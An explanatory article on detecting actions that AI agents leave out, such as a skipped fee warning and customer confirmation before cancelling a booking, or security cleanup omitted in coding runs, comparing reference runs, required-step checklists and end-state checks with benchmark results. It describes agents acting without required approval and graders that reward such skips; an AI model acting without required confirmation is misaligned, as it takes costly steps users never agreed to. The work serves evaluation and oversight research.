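# Detecting missing agent actions with reference runs, required-step checklists and end-state checks

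## What a missing action is and what a grader compares a run with

An AI agent is a language model connected to software it can operate. It exchanges messages with a user, looks things up, and changes records such as bookings, payments or files. Developers test agents by giving them tasks and scoring what they do. Most scores measure whether the agent completed the task, and most safety checks are designed to detect actions it should not have taken. An agent can also fail by leaving out something it should have done, such as asking before it deletes a file or warning the user before it spends money.

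The following case is invented. A customer asks an airline's support agent to cancel a booking. The ticket cost $400 and cancelling it costs $75. A correct run has six events:

1. The agent verifies the customer's identity (a tool call).
2. It fetches the booking (a tool call).
3. It warns the customer of the $75 fee (a message).
4. It asks whether to go ahead and gets an explicit yes (a message and a reply).
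5. It cancels the booking (a tool call).
6. It tells the customer that $325 will come back (a message).

The faulty run contains only events 1, 2, 5 and 6. The customer got the cancellation they asked for, the refund is correct, and the closing message is accurate. But the customer learned what the cancellation cost only after it had gone through, too late to decide against it.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) contains a log of a similar conversation handled correctly. The airline policy at the start of the log requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. A customer who booked by mistake about ten hours earlier gives a user ID, a reservation number and a reason, and then writes "Yes, please go ahead and cancel". Without that last message and the question before it, the log would be missing the same step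 as the invented run.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that an agent should pause for approval at agreed points and keep irreversible side effects to a minimum. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a section on user confirmations. If an agent skips a required confirmation and the grader misses the omission, the faulty run scores as highly as a correct one, so training on those scores rewards the skip.

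### Runs and graders

A *run* is the full record of one attempt at a task, with the messages, tool calls and tool results in order. Many papers call it a "trajectory", "trace" or "transcript". A *tool call* is a structured request to a program, such as a call to a cancellation function with a booking number as its argument, and the *tool result* is the program's response. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer-service benchmark, everything the agent does is either a tool call or a message. The two events missing from the faulty run are both messages, so neither involves a program.

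The *end state* is the condition of the environment after the run is over, and is distinct from the run itself. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end of the run that the flight is booked, but the end state depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

A *grader* is whatever scores the run, whether code, a language model or a person. A language model in this role is a *model judge*. Graders also differ in how much of the run they can read. Some model judges receive only the user's request and the agent's last message. Mohammadi (2026) points out in *trajectory-judge* that if a support agent refunds the correct amount without first checking that the order is eligible, its reply to the customer can match the reply of an agent that did check. In the airline example, event 6 is also the same in both runs.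 A judge that sees only the request and the last message can't tell such runs apart, however capable the model.

### Why an omission leaves no line

An *omission* is an action required in the run that the agent did not take. The faulty run has two omissions, the warning and the yes.

If the agent had instead cancelled the wrong booking, the run would contain a cancellation call with the wrong booking number, and a grader could find the error by comparing that call with the customer's request. In the faulty run, all four events are correct. The agent was right to verify identity and fetch the booking, the cancellation call names the right booking, and the refund figure is correct. A grader can approve each event and still miss the gap. To find it, the grader needs a statement from outside the run of what should have happened.

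One engine for in-car assistants makes this a literal subtraction. As *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes it, the engine takes the policy rules that apply to what the agent has observed so far, and works out which actions they demand. It then removes the actions the agent has already performed and those it is about to perform. The remainder is what the agent still owes. If a rule wants the windows closed and two stand open, the remainder is two closing actions. For the airline run, the required set is events 1 to 6, the performed set is 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the difference is 3 and 4. The arithmetic is trivial once someone has supplied the required set. (It also ignores order. A yes that arrives after the cancellation is in the run but does the customer no good.)

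Safety engineers who study human error work in the same order. In *SHERPA*, a method for predicting errors in skilled work, analysts first break a task into steps, then ask how each could go wrong. *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy* applies it to a procedure for opening a patient's airway. Its error codes include a check "omitted" and "information not communicated", which would fit a skipped confirmation and a skipped warning, but analysts can assign these codes only after they have listed the steps.

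Some omissions can also be described as wrong acts. "The agent failed to get a yes" can be rewritten as "the agent cancelled without a yes", which directs the grader to the cancellation call. The grader still needs the rule that a yes must come first, because nothing in the call itself shows this. Other omissions have no later act to point to. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that uses a secret key legitimately and then ends its run without removing it.

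Feng and colleagues had a language model sort the security failures in coding runs that had passed their functional tests. With GLM-5.3 as the agent, 56.92% of runs left out a required safety action and 30.00% included a forbidden act; a run could count under both. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the shares were 45.60% and 33.52%. These figures depend on how the sorting model distinguished omissions from forbidden acts. In one run, for example, an agent added a "remember me" login to a backup application but left out the server-side check that rejects expired sessions. Feng and colleagues class this as an omission, but it could equally be classed as writing insecure code, which is an act. The exact ratio is therefore less reliable than the broader finding that a search for forbidden acts alone would miss many unsafe runs.

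### Silent omissions

A *silent omission* is one that leaves the end state the same as in a correct run. The skipped warning and the skipped yes are silent here, assuming this customer would have accepted the fee. In both runs, the database ends with the booking cancelled and a $325 refund in progress.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides agent actions into those that read information, those that write to the environment, and those that communicate with the user. Only writes change the environment, so leaving one out will usually change the end state. Leaving out a lookup or a message can change the end state only indirectly, if the missing information would have changed a later write. This explains why missing confirmations and warnings so often go unnoticed.

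If the airline customer had refused to pay $75, a correct run would have left the booking intact, and the agent's failure to ask would have done visible damage. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, one type of planted fault is an agent that skips the eligibility check and refunds the full order total. When a full refund is due, the amount is correct and the fault is silent. When a restocking fee applies, the agent refunds too much, and the fault is what Mohammadi calls *loud*. Whether an omission is silent therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the omission itself. An agent that never asks will produce silent omissions with customers who would have agreed and loud ones with those who would not.

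### Three forms of reference

Whatever tells the grader what should have happened is a *reference*. Designers mostly use one of three forms, or a mixture.

An *end-state check* compares the environment after the run with the state a correct run would leave. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades customer-service agents this way. For each task, an annotator records the database changes a correct run makes, and the grader tests whether the final database is identical to the one those changes produce. If the user needed particular facts, such as a sum of money, the grader also searches the agent's messages for them. The faulty airline run passes both tests because the booking is cancelled, the refund is recorded, and the figure 325 appears in the closing message. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could violate the policy by processing a return without the user's explicit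 confirmation and still earn full marks.

A *reference run* is a recorded correct run of the same task, by an expert or a script, and the grader compares the new run with it. The software company LangChain publishes a package for this with several settings. In the strict setting, the two runs must have the same sequence of messages and tool calls, though the wording of messages may differ. The faulty run fails because after event 2 the reference run continues with a warning and the faulty run with a cancellation. In the "superset" setting, the new run must contain at least the tool calls of the reference run and may contain others. The faulty run passes because it contains all three tool calls, and the missing events were not tool calls. A designer can also give both runs to a model judge, which can check the new run for the warning and the yes recorded in the reference run.

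A *required-step checklist* is a list of actions the run must contain, each judged separately. For the airline task it might have six items, one per event, worded to include the order, such as "the agent told the customer of the fee before cancelling" and "the customer gave an explicit yes before the cancellation". On the faulty run, the grader marks four items as met and two as unmet, and the unmet items show what is missing. Code can check an item such as "the agent fetched the booking", but deciding whether a message amounted to a warning usually takes a model judge or a person. The list can come from an expert or from a model. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) use a language model to extract rules from the agent's own instructions, and their judges turn those rules into a checklist before searching the run for evidence.

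In practice, a grader can combine several of these forms. Anthropic's example grader for a refund request checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, checks that the run includes every tool call on a list, and has a model judge assess a few written statements. In the benchmark by Barres and colleagues, each task can use several kinds of checks, some on the final database and some on the conversation or the actions taken.

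### Recall and false alarms

A grader's recall and false-alarm rate describe how well it finds omissions. *Recall* is the share of real omissions that the grader flags. A *false alarm* is a flag on a run that omitted no required action, and the false-alarm rate is the share of such runs that the grader flags.

Suppose that in 20 of 100 cancellation runs, the agent's only error is failing to get the customer's confirmation, and the other 80 runs have no errors. The grader flags 15 of the 20 and 8 of the 80, so its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%. A checklist could cause those eight false alarms by requiring a fee warning on every cancellation, even when the customer's ticket carries no fee.

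A detector can easily score perfectly on either recall or false alarms by doing badly on the other. Feng and colleagues gave 240 coding runs to Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to catch unsafe content. It reported no missing actions, so it raised no false alarms but had a recall of zero. In Mohammadi's test, a different 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step, flagged 99% of the runs with planted faults and all 100 clean runs.

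A grader's score also depends on whether one counts faulty runs or omissions. The faulty airline run has two omissions, the missing yes and the missing warning. A grader that finds only the missing yes has caught the one faulty run but only half of its omissions. Feng and colleagues count omissions. Their 120 faulty runs contain 339 omissions, and recall is the share of these that a model correctly names. To measure false alarms, they reran the same tasks until they had 120 runs with no omissions, and any missing action that a model reports on one of those runs is an error. Because the faulty and complete runs cover the same tasks, a model can't score well merely by learning which kinds of task tend to go wrong.

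The number of correct flags also depends on how often agents skip the step. If recall is still 75% and the false-alarm rate is still 10%, but agents skip the step in only 20 of 1,000 runs, the grader raises 15 correct flags and 98 false ones. A reviewer then has to open seven or eight flagged runs, on average, to find each customer who was never asked.

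## What a grader finds when it has no reference

Writing a reference takes work, but a model judge can search for omissions without one. It reads the task and the run, and is prompted to identify required actions the agent left out. To do this, it has to work out which actions the task required and notice when one is missing from the run.

### Missing security steps in coding runs

ObligationBench, which Feng and colleagues released in October 2026, tests both jobs at once. Half of its 240 coding runs are faulty and half are clean. Each model gets the user's task and the complete run, but no description of what a correct run would have contained. It returns a list of safety-critical actions that the agent still had to take when it stopped.

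To build the set, Feng and colleagues sampled 1,000 tasks from three software-engineering benchmarks and ran agents based on four different models, which gave 5,684 usable runs. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, picked out runs likely to contain omissions and drafted a list of missing actions for each. Two software engineers, both with more than five years' experience, then corrected the drafts independently. Their complete lists agreed on 82.2% of the candidate runs, so they disagreed on more than one in six even though they had started from the same drafts. They settled these disagreements by discussion and discarded the ambiguous cases.

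Most of the 339 omissions are failures to perform security duties. The agent left sensitive data readable, left a session or permission active after its purpose had ended, or failed to protect software, records or signing keys from misuse. No category covers a skipped confirmation or a missing fee warning, so the results apply to the airline example only by analogy. They may also be too pessimistic for it, because an airline's policy usually requires the customer to agree first, whereas the instructions for a coding task rarely include deleting a temporary file.

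The table shows four of the 14 existing models and ObligationGuard, a model that Feng and colleagues trained for this task. "Exact match" is the share of faulty runs for which the model's list was complete and contained nothing else.

| Model | Recall | Exact match | Faulty runs flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.97% | 9.17% | 93.33% | 20.83% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.79% | 9.17% | 90.83% | 20.00% |
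| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.15% | 10.00% | 63.33% | 4.17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.34% | 0.83% | 65.00% | 26.67% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.52% | 21.67% | 85.83% | 10.83% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best recall of the existing models. It flagged 112 of the 120 faulty runs but identified only 166 of the 339 omissions, and more than a quarter of the actions it listed for those runs matched nothing the engineers had recorded. Its list was exactly right for 11 runs. It also reported missing actions on 25 of the 120 clean runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash raised false alarms on only 5 clean runs, and 90.08% of the actions it listed for faulty runs were correct, but it missed two thirds of the omissions.

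GPT-5.6-Sol recovered less than half of a set of labels that it had drafted itself. The engineers' corrections to the draft may explain some of that, but a model that could list omissions reliably should do better on its own draft. Its role in building the benchmark also affects how far to trust the other scores. A run could enter the set as faulty only if GPT-5.6-Sol had spotted something missing, so the engineers never saw runs whose omissions it had missed entirely. Recall on ordinary runs could therefore be lower than in the table. GPT-5.6-Sol also decided whether a model's wording matched an engineer's label, though human reviewers agreed with it on 95% of a sample of 400 decisions.

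Feng and colleagues, averaging over five models, found that unaided judges missed a larger share of omissions when the duty to act arose early in the run and when the run contained more omissions. A duty arises, for instance, when the agent creates a file it will later have to delete. Recall was 42.82% when the earliest duty arose within four actions of the end of the run, and 25.48% when more than 16 actions followed it. In runs with one omission, recall was 58.33% and the models got the list of omissions exactly right 30.83% of the time. With five omissions, recall fell to 23.56% and no list was exactly right. The two effects may overlap, since a run with five omissions has more chances for one of the duties to arise early.

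### What training adds

ObligationGuard is Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 invented runs written by GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol first wrote a task and a list of the actions the agent would fail to take, then wrote a run with exactly those gaps. In one example, an agent restores a customer's invoices from an encrypted backup and needs a decrypted copy while it works, and the missing action in the label is deleting that copy. Recall was 57.52% with this method and 45.43% with the same amount of data written without planning the gaps first.

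The 8-billion-parameter ObligationGuard can outperform much larger models, which suggests that the larger models often failed to identify which actions were required. ObligationGuard learned to do this in training. But GPT-5.6-Sol wrote both the training runs and the first draft of the test labels, so part of the gain may come from learning that model's particular idea of a security duty. ObligationGuard still missed 144 of the 339 omissions. A 14-billion-parameter version reached a recall of 62.54%.

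Even an incomplete list can be useful if it names specific actions. Feng and colleagues gave a coding agent one piece of advice just before it finished each of 186 tasks. Without advice, 6.5% of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests. A general reminder to recheck for safety problems raised this to 8.1%. A list of missing actions from Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 12.4%, and one from ObligationGuard to 15.1%. The share of solutions that worked, whether or not they passed the security tests, hardly changed.

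### Deleted lines with the original in view

A judge may fail on ObligationBench because it didn't identify deleting the file as a required step, or because it did but missed that the deletion never happened. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removes the first cause by giving models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted. The models must identify the missing lines. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes). A short program could solve the task by comparing the two texts line by line. This is the simplest version of a judge's task when it has a reference run to compare with the run it is grading.

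The scores are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of the listed lines that really were missing, so a model can't score well by copying the whole original. In June 2025, Gemini-2.5-flash had the best average of 14 models, at 71.2%, followed by Claude-3.7-Sonnet at 69.6%. No model exceeded 40.0% on pull requests. Additions were much easier to find. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines into the poems instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5%, compared with 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on deletions.

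Fu and colleagues also found that models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, and they suspect that several deletions in a row are easier to report than scattered single ones. This finding is bad for graders because an agent's run is more likely to be missing one or two steps than half of them.

They also proposed an explanation based on *attention*, the mechanism most language models use to process text. At each point, the model scores the other positions in the text for relevance and draws information from those that score highly. It computes each score using the position's *key*, a list of numbers. An inserted line has its own keys, but a deleted line leaves none in the shortened copy, so there is nothing at the gap for the model to attend to.

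To test the idea, Fu and colleagues marked each deletion in the copy. Averaged over three models and two kinds of marker, scores rose by 35.7% relative to the unmarked versions. Claude-3.7-Sonnet rose from 66.9% to 83.3% with the better of the two markers. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't isolate it, because a marker also shows where the gaps are, which would help any reader, however it works internally. Fu and colleagues present the result as initial evidence. Markers can't help a grader find omissions, because whoever inserts them must already know where the omissions are.

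Later scores make a hard limit unlikely. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) tested a format for describing benchmarks by having a coding agent rebuild AbsenceBench, once from its paper and once from a description in that format. Claude 4 Sonnet scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers in both versions. On pull requests it scored 44.65% in one version and 23.36% in the other, and most of its errors were false alarms. It found nearly all the deleted lines, with recall of 99.91% and 92.61%, but it also listed an average of about 9 and 23 lines per pull request, respectively, that weren't missing, when fewer than 4 had been deleted. The higher-scoring version's prompt directed the model to the changed lines of code, and this clearer statement of what could be missing removed more than half of the false alarms.

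These scores depended on the procedure as well as the model. Benjelloun and colleagues' pooled results were much lower in a first attempt, and they reached the final ones by splitting the work into smaller batches and rerunning those that failed automatic checks. The leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original models in June 2026, so it can't show how models released since then perform. Even a near-perfect score wouldn't establish that a model can detect missing actions in agent runs. Two correct runs of the same task differ in wording almost everywhere, so a judge has to recognise that a warning is missing in substance, which is harder than finding a line with no exact match.

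### Knowing the step and noticing its absence

The two benchmarks suggest two separate reasons a judge may miss an omission. It may not know that the step was required, which a reference fixes by stating the requirement. It may also overlook the gap even with the requirement in front of it. AbsenceBench showed this second failure when the full answer was available, so a longer or better reference may not be enough.

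Clinical notes are a closer parallel to grading than poems are. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave model judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a written note of it. They deleted a fact from some notes, added or altered one in others, and kept an intact version of each for comparison. Across eight judge designs, the judges scored the flawed note below the intact one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, and 50% to 63% of the time when one was deleted. These figures count ties as half, and guessing would give 50%.

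Asking the judge to check for completeness didn't solve this. When one judge was asked, yes or no, whether a note was faithful to the transcript, it flagged 9.6% of the notes with a deleted fact and 8.9% of the intact ones. When the question also covered completeness, it flagged 40.3% and 31.8%, so it had mostly become more likely to flag any note. Asking eight times and combining the answers didn't usefully improve the results, and neither did letting a program rewrite the prompt while keeping a single overall verdict.

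Detection did improve when the judge first listed the facts that the transcript established and then checked whether each one was in the note. Fox and colleagues built one such procedure, which found 24.6% of the notes with deletions at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. An automatic search for better prompts produced another, which found 36.9% at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to having a list of concrete facts and the rest to the separate verdict on each. That supports judging a checklist item by item, but both procedures still missed most of the flawed notes, and neither worked when the deleted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

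The eight basic judges had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, to keep costs near those of everyday use. A judge from the Gemini family, which could not run with reasoning switched off, did somewhat better. It flagged about 20% of the notes with deletions, with a false-alarm rate below 4%. In their own production evaluations, Fox and colleagues use one of the other judges they tested, so they have a stake in the subject.

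Reasoning may help a good deal when the requirement is simple. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version the model judged each word separately, and in the other it wrote out all the words that fit. The largest Qwen2.5 model had an F1 score of 0.77 on the separate judgments and 0.48 on the written list. For GPT-5.1, the gap between the two was 0.259 without reasoning and 0.008 with it. But when the models had to write tests for a program from a prose description, reasoning didn't help GPT-5.1 and only narrowed the gap for a Claude Opus model.

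In the same study, Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, and models with 7 to 14 billion parameters noticed a wrong extra entry six to seven times as often as a missing correct one. Reasoning handles short rules such as "Get an explicit yes before cancelling" well. But the security requirements of an open-ended coding task are more like the program tests, since no sentence in the task defines them all.

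### The same reviewer with and without help

A designer would most like to see one judge grade the same runs twice, with and without a required-step checklist. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this for coding agents. Its reviewers read a task and the agent's patch (its changes to the code), then accept the patch, reject it or answer that they are uncertain. In one real example, an agent had to make a program reject values other than true and false. The patch looked right and came with a test, but it still allowed the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to true.

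Guo and colleagues deleted a necessary branch of logic from each of 15 correct patches, leaving code that still ran. With no hint in the prompt, GPT-4.1 rejected 8 of the 15 and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 1. Both rejected all 15 when the prompt included a note naming the missing item. An empty section in the same place did not have this effect, so the gain came from the content of the note. This result is an upper limit on how much a reference can help, because the note pointed directly at the gap. With a checklist of every required step, the judge still has to find the missing one.

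Nobody could supply a note known to be correct for real patches, so the reviewers instead received an organised summary of the patch with the task's requirements and unchecked suggestions about what might be missing. In a set of 32 runs, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty patches but also rejected 86% of the good ones. When given the patch alone, it had caught only 27% of the omissions but had rejected almost no good patches. Like the completeness question in the clinical study, the unchecked suggestions increased both correct and false flags.

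GPT-4.1 classified all 122 of the remaining runs correctly when its prompt included a reliable reference, the results of the benchmark's official tests. With the unchecked summary, it had caught 69% of the faulty patches in that group and rejected 62% of the good ones. Official test results nearly reveal the answer, though, and a developer grading new work doesn't have them. Guo and colleagues replaced them with automatic checks and tests that a model had written, and used Llama-3.1-8B for cases that these checks and tests didn't settle. This system caught 76% of the faulty patches but rejected 66% of the good ones.

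## Deciding which actions were required

A list of required actions helps a grader only if it is correct. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 unchecked suggestions about what a patch might be missing, it rejected good patches along with faulty ones. Writing the list usually starts with the policy the agent works under, and turning a sentence of policy into a checkable requirement takes several decisions.

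A typical rule in the airline policy from the benchmark by Barres and colleagues requires the agent to "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed" before any action that updates the booking database. A person would roughly know how to follow this rule, but grading also requires knowing which actions update the database, which details belong on the list, and whether a customer who agreed in their first message has to agree again.

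It is even unclear which actions the sentence covers. The policy lists booking, modifying flights, editing baggage, changing cabin class and updating passenger information in brackets, but not cancelling. The benchmark's retail policy has an almost identical sentence, and its list begins with cancelling. The agent may cancel a booking without asking if the airline list is complete, but must ask if the list only gives examples, because a cancellation updates the database. The second reading seems more sensible for an action that is hard to undo, but two careful graders could disagree, so the designer has to choose before scoring any runs. For the invented airline, the sentence is assumed to cover cancellations.

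### The four parts of an obligation

An *obligation* is a required action together with its trigger, its deadline and its excuses. The *trigger* is the event or condition that makes the action due. The *deadline* is the last point in the run at which the action still counts, and an *excuse* is a condition under which the agent may leave it out. The faulty airline run breached two obligations:

| | Confirmation | Fee warning |
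|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to cancel a booking | The agent is about to cancel a booking that carries a fee |
| Action | The agent lists the booking, fee and refund and asks whether to go ahead, and the customer agrees | The agent tells the customer the amount of the fee |
| Deadline | Before the cancellation call | Before the customer agrees |
| Excuse | The customer has already approved this cancellation on these terms | The customer has already shown that they know the fee |

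Each part prevents a different grading error. Without the trigger, a grader expects a fee warning on tickets that are free to cancel. Without the deadline, it accepts a yes that arrives after the booking is cancelled. Without the excuse, it flags an agent for not repeating a question the customer had already answered. Conditions are also easy to lose in transcription. When Sharma and colleagues checked ten rules that a model had extracted from agents' instructions, nine were sound and one was missing its condition.

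The agent can ask for confirmation, but only the customer can give it. Suppose the customer decides to keep the ticket after hearing about the $75, and the agent leaves the booking alone. That run is correct, but it would fail a checklist item that reads "the customer gave an explicit yes." With the trigger in place, the item doesn't apply because the agent never canceled the booking.

Graders can't observe some required steps. The airline policy requires the agent to make sure a booking qualifies for cancellation before calling the cancellation function, because the function doesn't check this. A booking qualifies if, for example, the customer made it within the last 24 hours or the airline cancelled the flight. The agent's check happens inside the model, so a grader can see from the run only that the agent fetched the booking first and that the booking did qualify. Code can check a checklist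 item such as "the agent fetched the booking before cancelling it", but an agent that fetched the record and ignored it would also pass.

### Precedence and response rules

Most requirements about the order of events are one of two types. A *precedence rule* forbids one event until another has occurred. For example, the agent must not cancel before the customer says yes. A *response rule* requires an action after a trigger. For example, after cancelling, the agent must tell the customer about the refund before the run ends.

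Both patterns come from software engineering. In 1999 Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a survey of more than 500 program specifications and found that most fitted a small catalogue of patterns, including precedence and response. Maja Pesic, Wil van der Aalst and colleagues later built both into Declare, a language that describes a business process by the constraints it must satisfy. This suits agents because a Declare rule restricts only the steps it mentions. The agent may look up the weather between the yes and the cancellation without breaking the rule.

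Temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, makes the two shapes exact. The precedence rule is

(¬cancel) W yes

where ¬ means "not" and W, "weak until", means that the left side holds at every event until the right side occurs, or throughout the run if the right side never does. In the correct airline run, the yes is event 4 and the cancellation is event 5, so the formula is true. In the faulty run, the cancellation comes with no yes before it, and the formula is false from that moment, whatever happens later. The response rule is

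G (cancel → F refund message)

where G means "at every event in the run", the arrow means "if this, then that", and F means "now or at some later event". Both airline runs satisfy this formula, because both end with event 6.

The original form of this logic describes programs that never stop. In such a program, a missing action could always still come, so no finite record could prove that a response rule had failed. In 2013 Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi set out the theory of a version for finite sequences, in which F means "now or later, up to and including the last event". A grader needs this version because agent runs end, but it makes the result depend on where the run ends. If a step limit cuts off a run just after the cancellation, the rule fails because the refund message is missing, even though the agent might have been about to send it. Designers can score such runs separately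 or leave them out of the omission count.

The benchmark's policies include response rules. To hand a customer over to a human, the airline agent must call the transfer function and then send a fixed sentence asking the customer to hold. After a customer resets their phone's network settings, the telecom agent must tell them to restart the phone so that the changes take effect. An agent could do every earlier step correctly and still omit the hold message or the restart instruction.

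An agent that does nothing, for example by refusing every request, satisfies both kinds of rule. If it never cancels, it can't cancel too early and doesn't have to send a refund message. These rules therefore need a separate test of whether the agent completed the task.

### Whether a yes covers this cancellation

Once the customer has said yes to anything, the precedence formula stays true for the rest of the run, so it can miss later cancellations that the customer never approved. Declare has a stricter version, *alternate precedence*, which requires a new yes before each cancellation. But customers often approve two things at once, so this version can flag cancellations that were approved.

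The alternative is to compare the terms. *Binding* means tying a yes to the particular booking and fee that the customer agreed to. *Freshness* means that those terms still hold when the agent acts. Suppose a customer has two bookings, A and B:

| What happens in the run | Correct verdict | Plain precedence | Alternate precedence | Yes matched to booking and fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer approves A, agent cancels A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
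| Customer approves A, agent cancels A and B | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Customer approves A and B in one reply, agent cancels both | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Customer approves A at $75, fee rises to $120, agent cancels A | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag |

Only the last column is right every time. Under its rule, before each cancellation of booking *b* at fee *f*, the customer must have agreed to cancel *b* at a fee of at least *f* and not withdrawn that agreement. "At least" avoids a false alarm when the fee falls, since a customer who accepted $75 would presumably accept $50. The withdrawal condition covers a customer who says yes and then writes "actually, hold on".

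To apply the rule, the grader has to read the booking number from the cancellation call, read the fee from the latest tool result, and work out which booking the customer's reply refers to. Code can do the first two, but the third often needs a model judge unless the interface collects the approval in a structured form. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes such an interface. Before one of OpenAI's personal agents pays through ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. If the run includes a record of that screen, code can match the approval to the payment with a simple comparison.

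### When the customer has already answered

An agent can leave out a question if someone has already met the need for it. Suppose the airline customer opens with "I know about the fee on that booking, go ahead and cancel it". The agent verifies their identity, fetches the booking and cancels it. This run contains the same four agent actions as the faulty one, with no warning or question, but it omits nothing required. Both steps were meant to ensure that the customer knew about the fee when deciding to cancel, and this customer did. A grader that looks for a warning only in the agent's messages would wrongly fail this run.

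A cautious designer might accept the excuse only if the customer names the amount, because someone who expects a $25 fee hasn't agreed to pay $75. This stricter rule is defensible for large sums, but it also flags more runs that most reviewers would call fine.

An agent may need to confirm details even when the user has given general permission to act. In one example in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. The recommended reply lists the dates, the hotel area, a total budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and asks whether to start. The user had approved booking in general but hadn't agreed to a price. Once the user accepts the list, that approval covers the flights, the hotel and the transfers, provided the agent stays within the limits. A grader that required new approval before each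 reservation would raise several false alarms on the recommended behavior.

Users can also give approval outside the conversation. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user has turned on a setting that applies code changes automatically, and the assistant edits the file without asking. A grader that reads only the messages would wrongly mark the edit as unapproved, so the record of the run needs to include settings like this one.

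Some policies state that a step is required even when the agent has a plausible reason to skip it. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate customers by email, or by name and postcode, even if they have already supplied their user ID. If the policy had not mentioned the user ID, a grader could reasonably have treated it as enough.

### What the developers' own documents require

Company-wide documents are broader than an airline's policy, and their clauses on asking and warning range from precise to very open. The *Model Spec* passages discussed here come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarizes the two later updates and lists no change to the sections on agents, though both summaries mention small unspecified edits.

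OpenAI's clause that is easiest to check concerns what it calls a scope of autonomy, an agreement between user and assistant that covers, among other things, "When the assistant must pause for clarification or approval". OpenAI recommends recording the scope in fields such as permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost. If the London agent's record has a maximum of $4,000 and the next reservation would take the total to $4,300, the agent has to seek approval before booking. Code can detect a missing approval request by adding up the bookings, because the trigger, the action and the deadline are all in the record.

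Other clauses depend on judgement. If the user may have made a mistake, or if it is unclear where an instruction came from, OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards checking with the user before doing anything that could be costly. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a similar sentence: "Claude should ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity." Anyone reading the run can see whether the agent asked, but reviewers can disagree about whether it was required to, because they may differ on whether a request was ambiguous or an action costly.

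One of Anthropic's firmest requirements is that Claude refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when there is a risk to human life, whatever the business deploying the model has instructed. A referral is easy to find in a transcript, but deciding whether one was required may mean inferring the risk from a few sentences.

Test designers can remove much of this disagreement by building the trigger into the task. For example, if a customer asks to cancel "my Chicago flight" and the database holds two of them on different days, the request is clearly ambiguous. In runs with real users, a person or a model judge has to decide whether the trigger held. Ideally, they should use only the part of the run before the agent acted, because knowing that the agent guessed correctly makes the request look clearer than it was.

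The airline clause is much closer to the precise end, because the cancellation call that triggers it and the deadline for the yes are both visible. Deciding whether "sure, do it" counts as an explicit yes still takes a little judgement. Sharma and colleagues give recognising such equivalents as an example of a check that needs a model judge, whereas code can check data formats. They recommend separating the two kinds of rule so that each goes to the right kind of grader.

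Both companies also treat excessive asking as a fault. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests", which would make the important ones useless. Anthropic doesn't want needless check-ins on simple agentic tasks. Requiring confirmation for every action is therefore not a safe default. Each unnecessary requirement marks correct runs as failures, and if developers train on the scores, it teaches the agent to ask too often.

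Anthropic's document has relatively few firm rules. Anthropic accepts that rules "make violations easier to identify", but they also fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, so it would rather have Claude use judgement, as an experienced professional does, than follow "rigid checklists". It makes an exception where errors are severe enough that predictability matters most. A grader can reasonably take the same approach. Payments, deletions and cancellations justify fully specified obligations, but the tone of an email probably doesn't.

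There is little official practice to follow. OpenAI has published an evaluation of how well its models comply with the *Model Spec*, but the test prompts cover text-only interactions. The company planned to add agentic settings later.

### Duties that nobody wrote down

Sharma and colleagues describe a run in which a customer called Sophia has seven reservations and suspects that some are duplicates. The agent finds the clashes and asks whether she wants to cancel any. She names two, and it cancels both. The database ends in the correct state, and the benchmark gives full marks. Sharma and colleagues' system still records a missing step, because the agent didn't fetch the reservations again to confirm that the cancellations had worked.

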